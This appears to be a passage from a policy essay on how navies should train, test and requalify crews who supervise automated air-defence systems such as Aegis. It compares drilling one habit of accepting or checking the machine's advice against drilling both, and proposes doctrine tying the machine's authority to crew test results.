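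These cases do not measure how much requalification would help, and testing every crew after every minor fix would keep weapons out of service. A force could instead require a new test only when an update changes what the machine does by itself or changes its error rate by more than a set amount. For Aegis, the rule should also cover doctrine statements, because a crew that rewrites them on entering a new region may change the machine's behaviour as much as any update from the manufacturer.

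### One habit or two

Montgomery would train operators only to let the machine act, while supporters of operator approval would train them only to check before every shot. Anyone who wants to vary the machine's authority according to the threat has to train operators in both habits and in switching between them.

The argument for training operators in one habit for both settings is that repetition makes the habit harder to lose. Driskell and Johnston cite a study in which soldiers kept practising the assembly of a machine gun after they had mastered it. Eight weeks later they made 65 percent fewer errors than a control group. Automatic responses also take less attention, which is scarce under stress. But people who have repeated one response many times may keep using it after it has become wrong.

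Hawley distrusts drill for that reason and wants operators who can think critically about an unfamiliar situation. Driskell and Johnston partly disagree, citing their experiment in which people who had learned to quickly consider a few options did better on a realistic, time-pressured task than people who had learned to weigh everything. The two positions may be closer than they look. In the TADMUS research, officers judged contacts mostly by matching them to earlier experience, so a quick judgement is likely to be only as good as that experience. Crews who had met few friendly aircraft in training would be quick to misidentify them.

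A second habit can work when the signal for it is unmistakable. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) gives the example of Navy F/A-18 pilots, whose manual tells them to stay "out of the loop" during a catapult launch. They keep their hands off the stick because the computer sets the correct angle and a pilot's corrections make a crash more likely. They keep watching, and take over once the aircraft is safely away. Pilots can't miss the catapult firing, but an air-defence crew has no such clear signal when peace turns into war or when jamming starts to degrade its radar.

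The figures from the calibration example show how much confusion a force could tolerate if the crew spends half its time in each condition.

| Habit | Score in clear conditions | Score under jamming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always accept the machine's advice | 90 | 60 | 75 |
| Always check it | 85 | 70 | 77.5 |
| Accept in clear conditions, check under jamming | 90 | 70 | 80 |
| Two habits, always the wrong way round | 85 | 60 | 72.5 |

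A crew with two habits does better than one that always checks, if it uses the wrong habit less than a third of the time. That leaves plenty of room for error, but the gain is small, at 2.5 points in 100. The gain from accepting without checking in clear conditions would be larger if checking also made the ship miss a chance to intercept a fast missile.

The table also shows why "check in peace, trust in war" is too simple a rule to drill. Checking helps most when the radar is jammed, and an enemy is more likely to jam it in war. Crews should learn to recognise when the machine's reliability or the mix of contacts changes, and to adjust how much they check the machine.

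They would also have to practise switching between the two settings. Driskell and Johnston report that long practice on two tasks separately does not seem to help people do both at once. Switching habits is a different problem, but it would be unwise to assume that a crew that has drilled each setting on different days can switch between them during an attack. A useful exercise would start as a quiet patrol and turn into a raid without warning. In some runs the order to switch would come late or not at all, and in others the raid would end while airliners were still crossing the area. A ship could run the exercise in simulation with its launchers disabled.

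### What doctrine would have to require

Directive 3000.09 already requires the services to certify operators' training, but it does not set a passing score. A doctrine could require each crew to show how often it accepts correct and wrong labels at the speed of a real attack, in every setting it may use. It could also specify how many errors testers must plant, how often crews must rehearse the change of setting, and which updates cancel a qualification. Kahn points out that armed forces are better placed than most organisations to enforce such rules because they control who uses a system and how those people train.

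Operators would have to qualify together as a crew as well as individually. The Vincennes and the Gettysburg both had people who could operate the equipment, but part of each crew's failure was in what its members told one another. A crew that lost its air-defence officer and two console operators would therefore need to qualify again, which would give personnel managers a reason to keep crews together.

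The hardest rule to enforce would be the one tying the machine's authority to the crew's test results. A crew that failed the test for automatic fire could still sail, but only with the launch key off, and the Navy would have to decide whether to send that ship near Fiery Cross Reef.
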